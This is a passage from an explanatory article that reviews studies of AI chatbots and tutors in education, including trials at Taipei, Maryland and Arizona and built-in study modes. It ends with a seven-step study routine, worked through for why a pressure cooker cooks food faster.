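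Borchers and colleagues also had the model continue the students' thoughts as a novice would. After one student said "Two atoms", the model set out a method for the whole problem. They think LLMs do this because they learn from experts' finished solutions, which leave out the hesitation and wrong turns, and human experts misjudge beginners for a similar reason. The study was small, with ten students in one subject, and used minimal prompts, and newer models may do better. But a learner shouldn't take a chatbot's move to harder material as evidence of progress.

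Estimates based on a record of what a student has done seem to work better. In a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools, all the students had a chatbot, but only some got practice problems chosen by an algorithm that tracked their work and conversations. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* reports that these students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam than those who got the problems in a fixed order. The gain came almost entirely from greater engagement, such as more time and more attempts, although they hadn't done more problems or harder ones. Complete beginners gained most.

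Microsoft (2025), by contrast, concluded from a review of research that students should master the basics of a subject before using AI. The Taipei trial doesn't contradict this, because it compared two ways of choosing problems and had no group without a chatbot.

People studying alone can keep such a record by listing each question with the date, their answer and the confidence they wrote beside it. They can use the list to see which subjects to return to, and paste it into a new conversation when asking for more questions.

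### Tutors that students may ignore

A large trial of a course tutor suggests that few students use an AI as an examiner unless someone makes them. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the University of Maryland wanted to offer an AI assistant to all 40,000 of its students, and its provost asked the researcher Jing Liu to study it first. In autumn 2025, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses. It ran on GPT-4o, drew on materials the instructors selected, and could either teach directly or act as a tutor.

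In this trial, students with an AI tutor got lower grades than students in other sections of the same course. Liu and colleagues also found that the students with the tutor viewed fewer pages of the course website, were active on fewer days, and took part much less in discussions, assignments and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations. Some of this is harmless, since a student who asks the tutor for a deadline doesn't need to look it up, but skipping a quiz isn't. Users of the tutor were also more likely to report asking their instructors fewer questions. Students whose parents hadn't been to university lost more than twice as much as the others.

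The study included 2,379 students, but the evidence on grades is weaker than it would be if they had been randomised individually, because the researchers randomised only 30 instructors. When courses without a matching section are included, the loss falls from 0.37 to 0.29 standard deviations, and chance could more easily explain it.

Although the assistant could have examined students all semester, about 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11% concerned practice or preparing for a test, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

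Kobler and colleagues also found that students left optional tutors unused for most of the semester, and nearly 60% of one tutor's use came in a single exam week. A smaller trial, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, found that a tutor for an introductory marketing course made no significant difference to students' performance or self-confidence.

Jiani Li, Yidong Liu and Yong Ye ran a preregistered trial with 583 students in 12 analytics courses. The students had different kinds of help with their practice problems and then sat an exam on paper. The AI tool that helped most during practice did the most harm in the exam, where its users scored 4.18 points lower than students who had practised with a search engine. A student who judged the tools only by how well practice was going would therefore have picked the worst one for the exam.

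Liu has also studied a tutor that schoolchildren did use. Barshay describes how 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona got access to Goblins, a mathematics website on which teachers set the problems and an AI tutor helps with each step. About half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, and their results in a state test were 0.11 standard deviations higher than those of similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The pupils who used it more may simply have been more motivated. But usually only about 5% of pupils use educational software as its makers recommend, and having teachers choose the problems probably helped get more pupils to use Goblins. People studying alone have to choose the problems themselves.

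### Study modes

The main chatbots now offer settings meant for learning. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini the following month. Anthropic has a similar learning mode for Claude. In each, the chatbot asks questions, gives hints and breaks an explanation into steps instead of answering at once. These modes do some of an examiner's work, but learners have to turn them on and can leave them whenever a question gets hard.

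There is little independent evidence about these modes. Google's own LearnLM team ran one large trial, which Contractor and Reyes describe. It randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils, either to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to carry on as usual. This design can test whether lessons with Guided Learning work better than ordinary ones, but it can't test whether Guided Learning works better than Gemini's normal answers, and a learner at home is choosing between those two.

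*AI literacy over tool design* (2026) describes a pilot in a programming course that compared a restricted AI tool with open access. It reports that the restricted tool made students more confident and more aware of how much they relied on AI. But the strongest students differed from the rest in having their own rules for when to use AI and understanding how it worked, and the tool did not teach either of these.

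### A study session

The evidence suggests a routine people can follow with any chatbot. Suppose Peter wants to know why a pressure cooker cooks food faster.

1. **Attempt.** He writes down his own answer before he opens the chatbot: "the pressure pushes the heat into the food". He also writes down two new cases to test himself on later, so the explanation can't give them away.
2. **Read.** He asks for an explanation and looks for the point where it disagrees with his answer. Water boils at a higher temperature under pressure, about 120°C in the cooker instead of 100°C, and hotter water cooks faster.
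3. **Close the window.** He leaves it closed for the remaining four steps, and waits until the next day if he can, because his memory of the wording will fade by then.
4. **Explain.** He writes the explanation from memory, with a reason for each step. If he can't say why the temperature rises, he has found what to read again.
5. **Solve a changed problem.** How would potatoes cook in an open pot at 3,000 metres? The air pressure is lower there, so water boils at about 90°C and the potatoes take longer.
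6. **Predict.** If he turns up the heat under an open pot that is already boiling, will the potatoes cook faster? He writes "yes, 70%".
7. **Check against something other than the model.** A kitchen thermometer shows the same temperature in a gentle boil and a fierce one, so he was wrong. For the mountain he can use a textbook or a table of boiling points.

After the check, Peter can reopen the chatbot, paste in his explanation and ask which points are missing. He can then compare its answer with his thermometer reading. He should also write down what changed in his thinking. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which students in a statistics course did this after first thinking alone and then working with ChatGPT.

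Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, but not the whole routine, though having some routine does seem to matter. In *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of reviewing a construction course. Students who used an AI without guidance did about as well as students who reread slides. The researchers concluded that the benefit of using an AI depends on how the conversation is structured, and proposed a five-step set of prompts.

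A complete beginner may get nothing from the first step and can start with a worked example instead. A learner who has time for only part of the routine should keep the third and fifth steps, because working on a new case with the chatbot closed is closest to what they will have to do later.
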